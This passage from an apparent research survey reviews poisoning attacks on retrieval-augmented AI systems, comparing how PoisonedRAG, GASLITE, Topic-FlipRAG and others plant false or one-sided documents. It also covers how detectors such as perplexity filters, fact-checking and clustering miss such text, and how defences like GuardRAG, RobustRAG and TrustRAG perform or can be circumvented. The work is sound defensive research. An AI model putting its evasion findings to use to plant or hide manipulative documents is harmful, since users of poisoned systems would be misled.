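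Knowledge of the retriever may also matter more for opinions than for false facts. In tests by Gong and colleagues, the attacker's side increased its share of the top three places by 37 to 45 percentage points when the attacker had full access to the ranking model, and by 22 to 26 points when the attacker targeted the retriever Contriever without access to it. The two tests used different ranking models, so access may not explain the whole gap. Access to the retriever made little difference for PoisonedRAG.

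Finally, an attack has to overcome what the model learned in training. This protects facts less than one might expect, since models often abandon even well-known facts when a document contradicts them. For opinions, a model's existing leaning could help or hinder the attack. Yang and colleagues point out that language models may already lean one way on contested issues, so part of the shift attributed to planted documents on the same side could come from the model itself. In their tests, Gemma 4 31B ended up much further from zero when the documents supported a proposal than when they opposed it. A leaning towards support would explain this, but so would several other things.

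These demands make suppressing an answer easier than replacing it with a chosen one. They also suggest that the difficulty of biasing opinions depends on how large a shift the attacker wants. A few short documents, all of which can be true, are enough to produce a slight lean across many questions. Reliably turning opposition into support is harder, and even the strongest attacks in these studies left many answers unchanged.

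### When several attackers want the same question

All the success rates so far come from tests with a single attacker. Chen, Zhang and colleagues argue that the questions most worth attacking, such as those about elections or competing products, will attract several attackers who want different answers. They built a benchmark called PoisonArena to test attacks under this competition.

They chose 100 questions each from Natural Questions and MS-MARCO and prepared eight plausible wrong answers to each. In every round, between two and seven attack methods competed over the same question, each promoting a different wrong answer. Each method planted five documents, and the generator received five passages in total. The researchers rotated the wrong answers among the attackers so that nobody benefited from having the most believable one. These are the main results, for Natural Questions with Llama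 3 8B:

| Attack | Success alone | Success in competition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GASLITE | 87% | 58% |
| PoisonedRAG, white-box | 84% | 12% |
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 74% | 8% |
| AdvDecoding | 49% | 11% |
| CorpusPoison | 41% | 6% |
| ContentPoison | 36% | 1% |
| GARAG | 7% | 1% |

Some of this decline is expected because the system gives only one answer. Two equally good attackers can each win at most half the time on average, and four can each win at most a quarter. But the losses varied widely between attacks. Without competitors, white-box PoisonedRAG was nearly as successful as GASLITE, but in competition it was far less successful. AdvDecoding overtook black-box PoisonedRAG in competition, although its success rate without competitors was 25 percentage points lower.

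To summarise who beats whom, the researchers gave each attack a strength $\theta$, using a standard model for ranking competitors from the results of their contests:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j)=\frac{e^{\theta_i}}{e^{\theta_i}+e^{\theta_j}}$$

GASLITE's strength was 1.69 and white-box PoisonedRAG's was 0.11, which implies that GASLITE would win about 83% of the contests between them that had a winner.

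Most of the difference seems to come from retrieval. Alone, white-box PoisonedRAG filled 98% of the five places in the prompt, but in competition it filled only 18%, so a planted document that outranks ordinary text may not outrank other planted documents. GASLITE, which is particularly good at getting its documents retrieved, kept nearly all of its places. When the researchers bypassed the retriever and put one document from each method directly among the retrieved passages, the two were almost equal, at 74% for GASLITE and 73% for PoisonedRAG.

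PoisonArena also complicates the finding that rewording questions defeats the older attacks. Chen, Zhang and colleagues let the attackers prepare with several wordings of each question, then tested them on new wordings. Black-box PoisonedRAG succeeded 73% of the time when it was the only attack, almost the same as before. Its weakness in the Confundo tests may therefore have come more from preparing for a single wording, or from the chunking, than from a basic flaw in the method.

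These experiments cover only falsification. The researchers excluded questions with few plausible answers, such as yes-or-no questions. This rules out most contested questions, even though the researchers' leading example is elections. Competition would probably affect the other aims differently. On a contested question, two opposing campaigns might largely cancel out and leave a balanced answer, so both attackers would fail without the user noticing. An attacker who only wants to suppress the right answer would benefit from competitors, because every other falsehood in the prompt also helps displace it.

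GARAG was originally designed to cause any wrong answer, but it scored 7% in PoisonArena, so a looser aim is not necessarily easier to achieve. PoisonArena only lets attackers add documents, so GARAG's altered copies had to compete with the intact originals, which still contained the right answer.

### An experiment that could settle the ranking

A fair comparison would test all three aims on one system, with the same corpus, chunk size, retrievers and generators. The attacker's knowledge and the length of the planted texts would also have to be the same. The questions can't be identical, since a contested question has no right answer to falsify, but they can share a topic. For each topic, researchers could pair a factual question, such as when a country abolished the death penalty, with a contested one, such as whether other countries should abolish it.

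Each response should then go through every applicable test, whatever the attacker's aim. Judges that weren't told the aim would record whether the response endorsed the chosen falsehood, whether it gave the right answer, which side it took, and whether the retrieved passages supported each claim. People would need to check a sample of the judgments for each aim, because a judge that is accurate about dates may be poor at identifying positions. Running the unpoisoned system several times would show how much its answers vary without an attack.

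It would also help to report separately how often a planted document is retrieved and how often it works once retrieved, as *Chain-of-Thought Poisoning Attacks against R1-based Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) does. If opinion attacks failed mainly at retrieval, their difficulty would depend on the retriever and the competing documents, whereas failures after retrieval would be due to the generator's tendency to balance opposing views.

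Even then, 70% on one test need not represent the same achievement as 70% on another. A better common measure is effort. Researchers could plant one document per question, then two, four and eight, and find the smallest number at which the attack succeeds on half of the questions:

$$n_{50}=\min\{\,n : \hat{p}(n)\ge 0.5\,\}$$

Here $\hat{p}(n)$ is the measured success rate with $n$ planted documents, excluding questions on which the unpoisoned system already gave the result the attacker wanted. Opinions should have two success rates, one counting any move towards the attacker's side and one counting only complete reversals, because the choice between them may change which aim is hardest to achieve.

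The amount of honest evidence should vary as well. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* did this by making two expanded versions of each dataset, adding texts that supported the right answer. For contested questions, the equivalent would be to add clean documents on both sides. Results should also be reported separately for questions that the generator answers confidently without documents and those on which it has no settled view. If a complete reversal still took the most documents at every level of honest evidence and prior belief, opinion bias would be the hardest aim. If the order changed between levels, difficulty would depend on the question and the corpus, and the aims could not be ranked in general.

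## Which kinds of poisoned text are hardest to detect?

Accurate but one-sided text is probably the hardest kind of poisoned text to detect. Each document can be fluent, true and openly published, and the bias may show only in the mix of documents the retriever selects. Planted falsehoods are in principle easier to detect, because a checker can compare them with the facts. It is uncertain how much easier, because many tests of filters used planted text with an accidental giveaway unrelated to its falsity.

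Detection also depends on who is looking. The operator of a system can inspect the corpus, the retrieved passages and the answers to many questions. A user typically sees one answer, perhaps with references. An operator's checks can look for four kinds of trace:

| What the check looks for | Which aims leave this trace |
| --- | --- |
| Unnatural wording | Any of the three, if the attacker sacrificed readability to rank higher |
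| False claims | Falsification always, and induced hallucinations in the attacks published so far; opinion bias only if the attacker lies |
| Disagreement with other passages | Falsification and induced hallucinations, if the system also retrieves correct passages; on contested questions, honest passages disagree too |
| Suspicious origin | Any of the three, depending on where and how the attacker publishes |

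### Unnatural wording

The usual measure of unnatural wording is perplexity, which is high when a language model finds a text improbable. For a text of $n$ tokens, $x_1$ to $x_n$, it is

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\Big)$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives each token after reading the ones before it. If every token had a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20. Some attacks search for strings of tokens that the retriever ranks highly, and the resulting gibberish has a high perplexity whatever the attacker's aim.

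A filter using such a score removes every passage that scores above a chosen threshold. Suppose five clean passages have perplexities of 10, 15, 20, 25 and 90, and four planted ones have 30, 35, 40 and 45. With a threshold of 50, the filter misses all four planted passages (a miss rate of 100%) and wrongly removes one of the five clean ones (a false-positive rate of 20%). Lowering the threshold to 28 reduces the miss rate to zero and leaves the false-positive rate at 20%.

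Researchers often report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen planted passage scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. In the example, the planted passage scores higher in 16 of the 20 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.80. A detector can have this fairly high AUROC and still catch no planted passages at the threshold the operator has chosen.

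In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Pushkal Kumar and Arvin Sahaym test filters against RAG poisoning. On the passages that Zou and colleagues released for Natural Questions, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.773, but the filter still missed every planted passage because its threshold was set to let nearly all clean text through. On medical passages that Kumar and Sahaym generated from the same attack's template, the same kind of filter missed only 6%. Its usefulness therefore depends heavily on the corpus and on who or what wrote the planted text.

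Attacks that plant fluent prose mostly pass this check. *DiscourseFlip* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared four attacks, all adapted to push opinions, and only the one that planted instructions and trigger text stood out from clean documents. *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* reports that its planted documents have a higher average perplexity than clean ones, but the scores overlap so much that any threshold would miss many planted documents or remove many clean ones.

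Planted text is sometimes more fluent than genuine text. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) compared 300 ordinary snippets of user-written web content with 300 that had planted text appended. The poisoned snippets had lower perplexity, so a filter for high perplexity would have discarded genuine snippets and kept poisoned ones. All three detection methods tested had an AUROC below 0.68. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) found the same reversal with financial documents. A filter for high perplexity missed every planted document, and a filter for low perplexity would have removed the clearest genuine ones. Hu and colleagues found that Confundo's texts had an average perplexity of 13, compared with 23 for the Harry Potter stories around them.

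Human reviewers may notice signs of poisoning that perplexity misses. For *SilentRetrieval* (2026), ten annotators with experience in language-processing research rated 600 documents, 150 of each of four kinds. They flagged 83.3% of the documents from an early corpus-poisoning attack, 56.7% of those from PoisonedRAG and 14.7% of those from the paper's own attack. The researchers note that a larger sample might show a detectable difference between their poisoned documents and ordinary ones. Human review is also hard to scale. At ten seconds per passage, one person would need 7,500 hours to read the 2.7 million passages in the Natural Questions corpus.

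### A giveaway in the benchmarks

Kumar and Sahaym's main finding concerns the target question, which the code released by Zou and colleagues copies word for word at the start of every planted passage. Genuine documents rarely contain a user's exact question, so a filter can do well by recognising the question without detecting anything false or manipulative.

Kumar and Sahaym examined 21 published evaluations of defences. At least 8 used planted text that contained the target question. Another 5 used text with a different giveaway, such as repetition or unusual length. In one of those, the clean passages were all 100 words long and the planted ones had 119 to 162 words, so word count alone distinguished them with an AUROC of 0.999. Only 2 clearly had neither giveaway, and the other 6 published too little information to tell. Twelve of the 21 gave no false-positive rate at the threshold the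 defence would use. Without that rate, a low miss rate means little, because a filter could achieve it by removing every passage.

To measure the effect, Kumar and Sahaym deleted the question from the released Natural Questions passages and changed nothing else. The retriever still selected 93% of the passages. These are the results for three filters, which Kumar and Sahaym re-implemented from published descriptions, and for a simple check that looks only for the question:

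| Filter | Miss rate with the question | Miss rate without it | False-positive rate, with and without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RAGuard | 0.191 | 0.763 | 0.065, 0.061 |
| RAGDefender | 0.045 | 0.172 | 0.025, 0.117 |
| TrustRAG, first stage | 0.000 | 0.070 | 0.149, 0.153 |
| Check for the question only | 0.000 | 0.882 | 0.025, 0.023 |

RAGuard, which scores each passage separately, went from missing about a fifth of the planted passages to about three quarters, while removing nearly the same share of clean passages as before. Its AUROC fell from 0.953 to 0.758. A better threshold would not have prevented the decline. With the false-positive rate fixed at 5%, the miss rate still rose from 0.216 to 0.796.

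A filter's threshold can also fail when its scores still help distinguish planted passages from clean ones. In a test on medical documents, the planted passages were all shorter than the clean ones until Kumar and Sahaym matched their lengths. After the change, a filter they had trained still had an AUROC of 0.953, which alone would give an operator no reason to suspect a problem, but it missed 98.6% of the planted passages at its normal threshold. With a threshold chosen to remove 5% of clean passages, it would have missed 32.1%.

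TrustRAG and RAGDefender held up better because they look for groups of similar passages, and PoisonedRAG plants five similar ones per question. An attack that planted a single document wouldn't create such a group. A high removal rate also doesn't guarantee a useful system. When Kumar and Sahaym ran TrustRAG's released code on the top five passages for each question, it removed 99% of the planted text, but it left no passages at all for 84 of the 100 questions because the top five had consisted almost entirely of planted text.

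Repeated questions appear mainly in factual falsification, where the attacker targets a particular question. An attack on a whole topic has no single question to repeat, and Kumar and Sahaym found a repeated question in only 2% of the 45 Topic-FlipRAG passages they examined. A filter that looks for repeated questions would therefore be of little use against opinion bias.

These experiments were small, with 40 test questions per corpus, corpora of 21,000 to 34,000 documents and one retriever in the main tests. Most of the filters were re-implementations and may differ from the originals. RAGuard's miss rate changed so much that these limitations do little to weaken the conclusion about benchmarks, but the exact rates may not apply to deployed systems.

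### False claims

A fact-checker can catch a planted falsehood that contradicts its reference source, but the source has to cover the claim, which is unlikely for a company's internal price list. The source also has to be current. Falsehoods presented as recent corrections are a particular problem, because an outdated source would contradict a genuine correction too.

Wu and Saxena tested whether fact-checking could distinguish their one-sided passages, which were meant to be accurate, from ordinary ones. They used WikiCheck, a tool that compares each sentence with Wikipedia and labels it as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. The support rate is the share of supported sentences among those that WikiCheck could judge either way:

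| Passages | Not enough information | Support rate among checkable sentences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One-sided, first direction | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| One-sided, opposite direction | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Ordinary | 0.71 | 0.63 |

These rates imply roughly 7 or 8 refuted sentences per 100 in the one-sided passages and 11 per 100 in the ordinary ones, so a filter based on refuted sentences would tend to remove the ordinary passages instead. Wu and Saxena suggest that the language model that wrote the planted text tended to include facts that a fact-checker could confirm.

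Truth-checking misses this kind of attack because the bias comes from what the passage leaves out. A passage about nuclear power would pass if it accurately described the accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima but never mentioned deaths from burning coal.

WikiCheck also gave no verdict on about 70% of the sentences in each group, partly because many were definitions or made sense only in context. A statement that is valid within its passage may look false in isolation, and Wu and Saxena acknowledge that the tool makes mistakes. Its results therefore don't prove that passages with refuted sentences contained errors, or that the planted passages, despite their higher support rates, were entirely accurate. A human check by Yang and colleagues found no unsupported claims in 252 one-sided documents, which is better evidence that such text can be accurate.

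Checking an answer against the retrieved passages misses both planted falsehoods and one-sided evidence. Yang and colleagues point out that an answer can faithfully restate one-sided evidence and still score well on standard measures of faithfulness. The check is useful mainly for detecting hallucination in the strict sense, where the passages don't support the answer.

### Disagreement with other passages

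A planted falsehood often contradicts correct passages on the same question, so an operator could look for passages that disagree with the rest. This check fails if the system retrieves no correct passage, and when passages do disagree, someone still has to decide which are wrong.

One defense, ReliabilityRAG, keeps the largest set of passages that don't contradict one another. Kumar and Sahaym's re-implementation missed 93.5% of the PoisonedRAG passages on Natural Questions while removing 45.8% of the clean ones. On all four of their corpora, it removed a larger share of clean passages than of planted ones, probably because the planted passages agreed with each other and so were part of the largest consistent set. This kind of check should work better against one planted passage among several correct ones, although clean passages often don't address the answer.

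Passages on contested questions normally disagree, so a lack of disagreement may be a better warning sign than a contradiction. If planted documents fill all the places in the prompt, the retrieved text becomes more consistent. Gong, Chen and colleagues left voting-based defences out of the DiscourseFlip tests because such defences favour the majority view, which could amplify the bias.

Looking for passages with unusual meaning is no more promising, because one-sided documents can closely resemble clean ones in topic, as Yang and colleagues note. A check for opinion bias therefore has to measure which side each passage takes, as Wu and Saxena's BiasDef filter attempts to do.

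### Influence spread over several documents

A falsehood can also be hard to find when no single document makes the case for it. In *Micro-Collaborative Poisoning*, Pereira, Maia and Praça (2026) studied an attack that spreads support for a false claim over several documents, each of which looks plausible alone. They scored each sentence from 0 to 100 for how visible the poisoning was. A sentence gets 45 points for containing the false claim and up to 35 more if it also contains names, dates or places from the question. Features such as instruction-like wording or unsupported claims to be official add fewer points.

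The score for a whole document combines three quantities:

$$\Delta=0.45\times 100\,\pi+0.35\,\bar P+0.20\,P_{\max}$$

Here $\pi$ is the share of sentences that score at least 70, $\bar P$ is the average sentence score and $P_{\max}$ is the highest. A document with five sentences that score 80, 20, 0, 0 and 0 gets 9 + 7 + 16 = 32, just above the limit of 30 for a "suspicious" document.

Most of the text in the distributed attack counted as normal under this measure. An earlier attack by some of the same researchers stated the falsehood directly, and far less of its text counted as normal. The difference comes partly from the measure itself, which gives the most points for stating the false claim, because the distributed attack was designed to state that claim less openly.

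The measure also requires the false claim and the correct answer as inputs, and an operator looking for unknown attacks has neither. Pereira and colleagues have therefore shown that the individual documents are less explicit, but not how often a working filter or a human reviewer would miss them. Unlike one-sided truth, this attack makes the system state a falsehood when it succeeds, so someone who checks the answer can find the error even if every document looked harmless.

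### Suspicious origin

An operator may know which website or account a document came from, when it appeared and what else that source published. These facts can reveal an attack even when the text looks normal. Such evidence depends more on how the attacker publishes the text than on the attack's aim, but attacks that bias opinions may leave more of it because they usually need several documents on the same topic. For example, several new documents that take the same side of a debate and come from one new account would be worth checking.

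When an attack borrows authority, as AuthChain and ToxicRAG do, the operator can also check where the documents claim to come from. If a page attributes a finding to a government agency, the operator can look for the finding on the agency's site. One-sided text that cites real sources would pass this check.

There is little evidence about how well such checks would work. Kumar and Sahaym's experiments included a score for each source's reliability, but they had assigned the sources themselves, and every planted document could be identified by its source alone. They therefore don't treat the results as evidence of detection. Three of the four attacks they reproduced don't specify where the documents come from. A harder and more realistic test would include planted edits to reputable sites and honest documents from new sites.

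### What a user can notice

A user who sees one answer can't compare it with the rest of the corpus or answers to other questions. In the DiscourseFlip study, Gong, Chen and colleagues asked students to judge whether a poisoned system's answers showed deliberate manipulation. The attack aimed to change opinions of Joe Biden and LeBron James by influencing answers to related questions.

| Students' judgment | Joe Biden | LeBron James |
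| --- | --- | --- |
| Manipulation of the actual target | 22% | 7% |
| Manipulation of something else | 52% | 41% |
| No manipulation | 26% | 52% |

Gong and colleagues conclude that the attack was largely imperceptible. Few students identified the target, but about three quarters of the students suspected some manipulation in the answers related to Biden. No group did the same task with clean answers, so it is unclear whether the students noticed the attack or were suspicious because they had been asked to look for manipulation.

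References let users investigate a response, but few do. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), participants checked citations in 9.77% of cases. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) measured behaviour across several chatbots and found the highest rates for ChatGPT, where users hovered over about 22% of references and clicked about 12%. Satisfaction stayed high even on systems whose references were less accurate. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which sources made people more confident in their responses, while verifying the sources helped them judge when to rely on the system.

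Users who check references can spot some bad ones more easily than others. In the 2025 citation study, participants who had checked the citations trusted answers with random citations no more than answers with none. Random citations are visibly irrelevant, but a planted document discusses the question and supports the answer. The user would have to consult another source to discover that a date is false, or already know the missing arguments to recognise a one-sided account.

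Induced hallucinations may be the easiest of the three for a user to notice, at least when the answer is as irrelevant as the one Confundo induced for the question about folding a quilt. But the user would probably mistake it for an ordinary malfunction and have no reason to report an attack.

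## What protects a system against planted false answers?

Several defences cut the success rate of factual attacks below 10% in tests, but each relies on a condition that attackers can break and honest documents sometimes break too. Much of the difficulty comes from agreement between passages. If five retrieved passages make the same claim in similar words, one kind of defence accepts the claim as well supported, while another discards the passages as a coordinated attack, and either can be wrong.

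Most of these defences work between the retriever and the generator, so an operator can add them without retraining either model. They check for false claims or coordinated text, so they would miss most evidence that is true but one-sided.

### Filtering passages one at a time

Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, describe a filter called FilterRAG. A planted passage has to match the question and also state the attacker's answer, so it tends to pack words from both into a short text. For each retrieved passage, a small language model answers the question from that passage alone. The filter then measures how densely the passage uses words related to the question and that answer:

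$$\text{density}(d)=\frac{\sum_{w}\text{freq}(w,d)}{\text{number of different words in } d}$$

Here $w$ runs over the words in passage $d$ that are close in meaning to a word in the question or the answer, and $\text{freq}(w,d)$ is the number of times $w$ occurs in $d$. If a passage has 50 different words and the related ones occur 12 times in total, its density is 0.24. The default threshold is 0.2, so the filter would remove the passage.

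The choice of threshold matters a great deal. These are the results on MS-MARCO with GPT-4 as the generator:

| Threshold | Planted share of the text passed on | Attack success | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.5% | 5% | 62% |
| 0.2 | 6.5% | 9% | 84% |
| 0.3 | 23% | 20% | 76% |
| 0.5 | 76.5% | 54% | 28% |

At 0.2, accuracy was almost the same as in the unpoisoned system (85%). At 0.1, the filter caught nearly all the planted text but also removed legitimate passages, and accuracy fell by more than 20 percentage points. The main objection to this kind of filter is that legitimate passages that answer the question briefly and directly look much like planted ones.

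Edemacu and colleagues responded by training a classifier, ML-FilterRAG, that combines density with other features, including perplexity. In the same test, it reduced attack success to 6% with 85% accuracy. But they trained it on passages from the same kind of attack, apparently written for the same questions, so it may do worse on attacks it wasn't trained on.

The test was also easy in other ways. The researchers set up every question to retrieve two planted and two clean passages, so the filter always had enough clean text to pass on. They tested only one attack, PoisonedRAG, whose black-box passages contain the target question. Including the question is enough to raise a passage's density.

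### Removing groups of similar passages

A filter can instead look for passages that resemble each other. *ShieldRAG* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier defence, TrustRAG, whose first stage groups the retrieved passages by their embeddings and looks for groups whose passages are suspiciously alike. It also checks how much wording the passages in a group share, to avoid discarding a clean passage that was grouped with planted ones.

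Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *GuardRAG*, base a whole defence on this idea. They examined 900 cases in which a system had retrieved planted passages, and in 896 of them the planted passages were closer to each other than to the clean ones. GuardRAG retrieves ten passages instead of five, drops near-identical copies, and groups the rest, with a distance limit that it sets separately for each question. It then gives each group of three or more passages a suspicion score:

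$$S=\cos(q,\mu)\cdot\log(|C|+1)\cdot\frac{1}{\sigma}$$

Here $q$ is the question's embedding, $\mu$ is the centre of the group, $|C|$ is the number of passages in it and $\sigma$ is their average distance from the centre. If two groups both have a similarity of 0.8 to the question, one with five passages at an average distance of 0.2 scores about 7.2, and one with three passages at an average distance of 0.5 scores about 2.2. GuardRAG removes the highest-scoring group and passes on the rest. If no group has at least three passages, it removes nothing.

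Jiao and colleagues tested it with five planted passages per question and six generators, from Llama 2 7B to GPT-5. The table gives average attack success, with accuracy under attack in brackets:

| Attack | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | MS-MARCO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 4.0% (87.5%) | 0.8% (88.0%) | 8.0% (85.5%) |
| PoisonedRAG, white-box | 6.0% (89.0%) | 5.7% (89.5%) | 16.2% (79.7%) |
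| PoisonCraft | 2.2% (94.7%) | 4.5% (95.7%) | 2.7% (94.8%) |

Without a defence, the black-box attack succeeded on 23% to 40% of questions with GPT-4o and 77% to 87% with Llama 2 13B. GuardRAG makes no extra calls to a language model, so it needs less computation than many other defences.

GuardRAG can mistake honest agreement between sources for a coordinated attack. Accuracy on clean HotpotQA questions was 90%, but when Jiao and colleagues added reworded versions of correct passages, GuardRAG removed 36% of the clean text and accuracy fell to 72%. Something similar could happen when a dozen newspapers each lightly rewrite the same news agency report. Exact copies do no harm because GuardRAG removes duplicates first. The researchers leave the problem of telling malicious coordination from legitimate agreement to future work.

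Attacks that need only one passage, such as CorruptRAG and AuthChain, are also a problem, because GuardRAG would remove the planted passage only if it happened to be grouped with clean ones. An attacker who knows about the defence can also make the planted passages less alike. Splitting them into a group of three and a group of two barely helped the attacker (6% success), but choosing them with feedback from GuardRAG raised attack success to 23% and left accuracy at 64%.

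### Answering from each passage separately

RobustRAG instead relies on agreement between passages. The generator answers the question once from each passage, without seeing the others, and the system builds a final answer from the words that recur across these answers. A planted passage can therefore corrupt only the answer generated from it. If ten passages each gave a date for the moon landing and three of them were planted, the right date would win by seven to three. The method has a mathematical guarantee that holds while the number of planted passages stays below a limit.

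In practice, a majority of clean passages doesn't guarantee a majority of votes for the correct answer. Many clean passages don't support that answer, as Zhang and colleagues found, but every planted passage adds a vote for the false one.

The vote also fails once planted passages dominate. Wei and colleagues re-ran RobustRAG with Llama 3.1 8B and five retrieved passages against a mixture of three attacks. Attack success across the three usual datasets was 15% to 22% with one planted document per question and 56% to 84% with five.

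Another objection is the added computation and delay. Wei and colleagues counted 11 model calls per question, compared with one for an undefended system, and the defended system took 3.4 times as long. Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, counted 31 to 36 calls with 50 retrieved passages.

Reading passages separately should also reduce accuracy when the answer depends on combining facts from several of them, as it often does in HotpotQA, but the evidence is mixed. Wei and colleagues found that RobustRAG reduced accuracy on clean HotpotQA questions from 55% to 43% with Llama 3.1 8B. Bin Munir and colleagues first measured 5% accuracy under attack on HotpotQA, then 67% after changing how often a word must recur to count. The second figure comes from only 30 questions, and they used a simplified RobustRAG and could not fully explain the discrepancy. Still, a gap that large is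 reason to distrust any comparison that tests RobustRAG at a single setting.

### How many planted passages can a majority absorb?

*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) avoids the repeated model calls by combining the passages before they reach the generator. It forms every group of $n$ passages from the top $K$ and represents each group by joining its passages' embeddings end to end. It then finds the smallest ball, centred on one of the groups, that contains more than half of all the groups. Finally, it averages the embeddings of the passages in that central group, giving more weight to passages closer to the question, and passes the average to the generator.

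The method needs more than half of the groups to be entirely clean. With $\varepsilon$ planted passages among the top $K$, the condition is

$$\binom{K-\varepsilon}{n}>\frac{1}{2}\binom{K}{n}$$

where $\binom{K}{n}$ is the number of ways to choose $n$ passages from $K$. For ten retrieved passages it works out as follows:

| Group size | All groups | Most planted passages tolerated | Clean groups at that number | Clean groups with one more |
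| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| 2 | 45 | 2 | 28 | 21 |
| 3 | 120 | 1 | 84 | 56 |

Larger groups tolerate fewer planted passages because each planted passage contaminates every group that contains it. One planted passage contaminates 36 of the 120 triples, and a second leaves 56 clean, fewer than the 61 needed.

If the retriever selected all five passages of a standard PoisonedRAG attack, the system would need to retrieve at least 11 passages to meet the condition with single passages, 18 with pairs and 26 with triples.

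When the condition holds, Tan and colleagues can limit how far the attack moves the combined embedding. Let $R$ be a radius large enough that a ball around the original result still contains more than half of the groups after any attack of the permitted size. The ball around the new result also contains more than half, so the two balls share at least one group. Going from one centre to the shared group and on to the other centre takes at most $2R$:

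$$d\big(\mathcal{F}(\mathcal{X}),\mathcal{F}(\mathcal{X}')\big)\le 2R$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the combined result, $\mathcal{X}$ and $\mathcal{X}'$ are the passages before and after the attack, and $d$ is the angle between two embeddings. Finding the exact ball is slow, so the working version approximates it, with a looser limit of three times an estimated radius.

This guarantee holds only if the retriever returns no more than $\varepsilon$ planted passages, which the operator can't check. The main text says that clean and planted passages needn't be clearly separated, but an appendix says they must be for the centre to be a clean group. According to the appendix, most clean groups must lie close together, and every group with a planted passage must lie further out. Planted text written to resemble its neighbours could break that assumption.

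The guarantee also limits only how far the embedding can move, so the answer can still be wrong. For Mistral 7B under PoisonedRAG, the reported limits are 1.23 to 1.37. The definition implies that these are radians, which would make them angles of roughly 70 to 80 degrees. Cosine similarity falls to zero at 90 degrees, so a shift within the limit could still change the meaning almost completely.

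The measured results are much better than the guarantee. In the main tests, the system retrieved eight passages, one of them planted, and grouped them in threes, which is the most the condition allows. Attack success was 0% to 9% across four attacks, six generators and three datasets. Without a defence, PoisonedRAG succeeded on 18% to 48% of questions with Mistral 7B. With the defence, that model's accuracy on clean questions fell from 61% to 60% on Natural Questions, 58% to 57% on MS-MARCO and 55% to 49% on HotpotQA. The paper also gives 38% for HotpotQA in what looks like the same test.

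Another test suggests that a majority of clean groups isn't the whole explanation. With 20 retrieved passages, four of them planted, only 4,368 of the 15,504 possible groups of five contain no planted passage. That is 28%, far short of a majority, yet attack success was still at most 2%. Averaging may account for much of the protection by blurring a specific false name. When Tan and colleagues gave the generator the text of the selected passages instead of the averaged embedding, attack success in the main comparison was 2% to 13%, compared with 0% to 3% with the embedding.

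PRA-RAG took about 6 seconds per question in these tests, compared with 26 to 27 for RobustRAG. With 16 passages, there are 560 possible groups of three, and the time rose to more than a minute. Sampling 200 of those groups cut it to about 12 seconds. PRA-RAG also needs a generator that accepts embeddings directly. For commercial models, Llama 3 8B first turned the averaged embedding back into text.

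### Checking passages against the model's memory

If planted passages outnumber clean ones, an independent source of information can help, and the most readily available one is the language model's knowledge from training. TrustRAG's second stage compares the remaining passages with that knowledge and tries to resolve any conflicts.

A strict check would also discard correct documents that contradict the model's memory, and operators use RAG partly to supply such documents.

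Bin Munir and colleagues try to avoid this in TRIS, which combines three filters. The first groups passages with a second embedding model and keeps the largest group. The second looks for the user's question near the start of a passage. The third compares each passage with the model's own answer and removes the passage only if it strongly contradicts that answer and shows no sign of a genuine update. If the model is unsure, the filter keeps the passage. On ten questions about events after the model's training, the third filter removed none of the 50 clean documents, while the other two removed all 30 planted ones.

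That is a reasonable answer for facts the model hasn't learned, though it is based on a tiny sample. Facts that have changed are harder to handle when the model still confidently gives the old answer. The exception for genuine updates should help, but CorruptRAG disguises its falsehoods as updates, and TRIS was tested only against PoisonedRAG and its variants.

Even on familiar facts, adding the memory check to the other two filters for every question raised attack success from 3% to 9% on Natural Questions and from 12% to 31% on HotpotQA, apparently because it discarded clean passages worded differently from the model's own answer. The check helped when the attacker got planted passages past the second filter by rewording the question inside them. In that case, it cut attack success on Natural Questions from 32% to 15% and raised accuracy from 43% to 61%, but added 16 to 19 seconds per question.

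### Which defences held in a common test?

The broadest comparison is RAG Security Bench, the test suite from *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. It covers 13 attacks, seven defences and 15 datasets. Seven of the attacks aim for a chosen wrong answer, including two that plant instructions instead of false claims. The other six try to make the system refuse. These are the ranges for the seven targeted attacks on Natural Questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the generator:

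| Defence | What it does | Attack success | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | | 51–97% | 1–33% |
| Paraphrasing | Rewords the text | 60–96% | 0–27% |
| Perplexity filter | Removes unnatural text | 50–98% | 0–34% |
| Norm filter | Removes passages with unusually long embeddings | 50–97% | 0–34% |
| Astute RAG | Compares passages with the model's memory | 33–69% | 23–48% |
| InstructRAG | Has the model explain which passages help | 36–62% | 37–57% |
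| RobustRAG | Answers from each passage separately | 23–31% | 39–46% |
| TrustRAG | Removes similar groups, then compares with memory | 3–6% | 68–72% |

Only TrustRAG resisted every targeted attack. TrustRAG and Astute RAG both use the model's memory, so memory alone can't explain the difference. TrustRAG first removes groups of similar passages, which probably matters a lot here because most of the passages retrieved in these tests were planted. Astute RAG and InstructRAG did much better against attacks that cause refusals, cutting the success rate of one from 87% to 1% or less.

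The design of the RAG system made some difference. Planted texts written for a simple system also worked on several of the six more complex designs, but much less well on FLARE, which skips retrieval when the model doesn't need it. Attacks were weaker in long conversations because the system rewrote the user's question before searching. Systems that retrieve images and agents that retrieve past solutions were also vulnerable. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was markedly more resistant than the other nine language models tested as generators.

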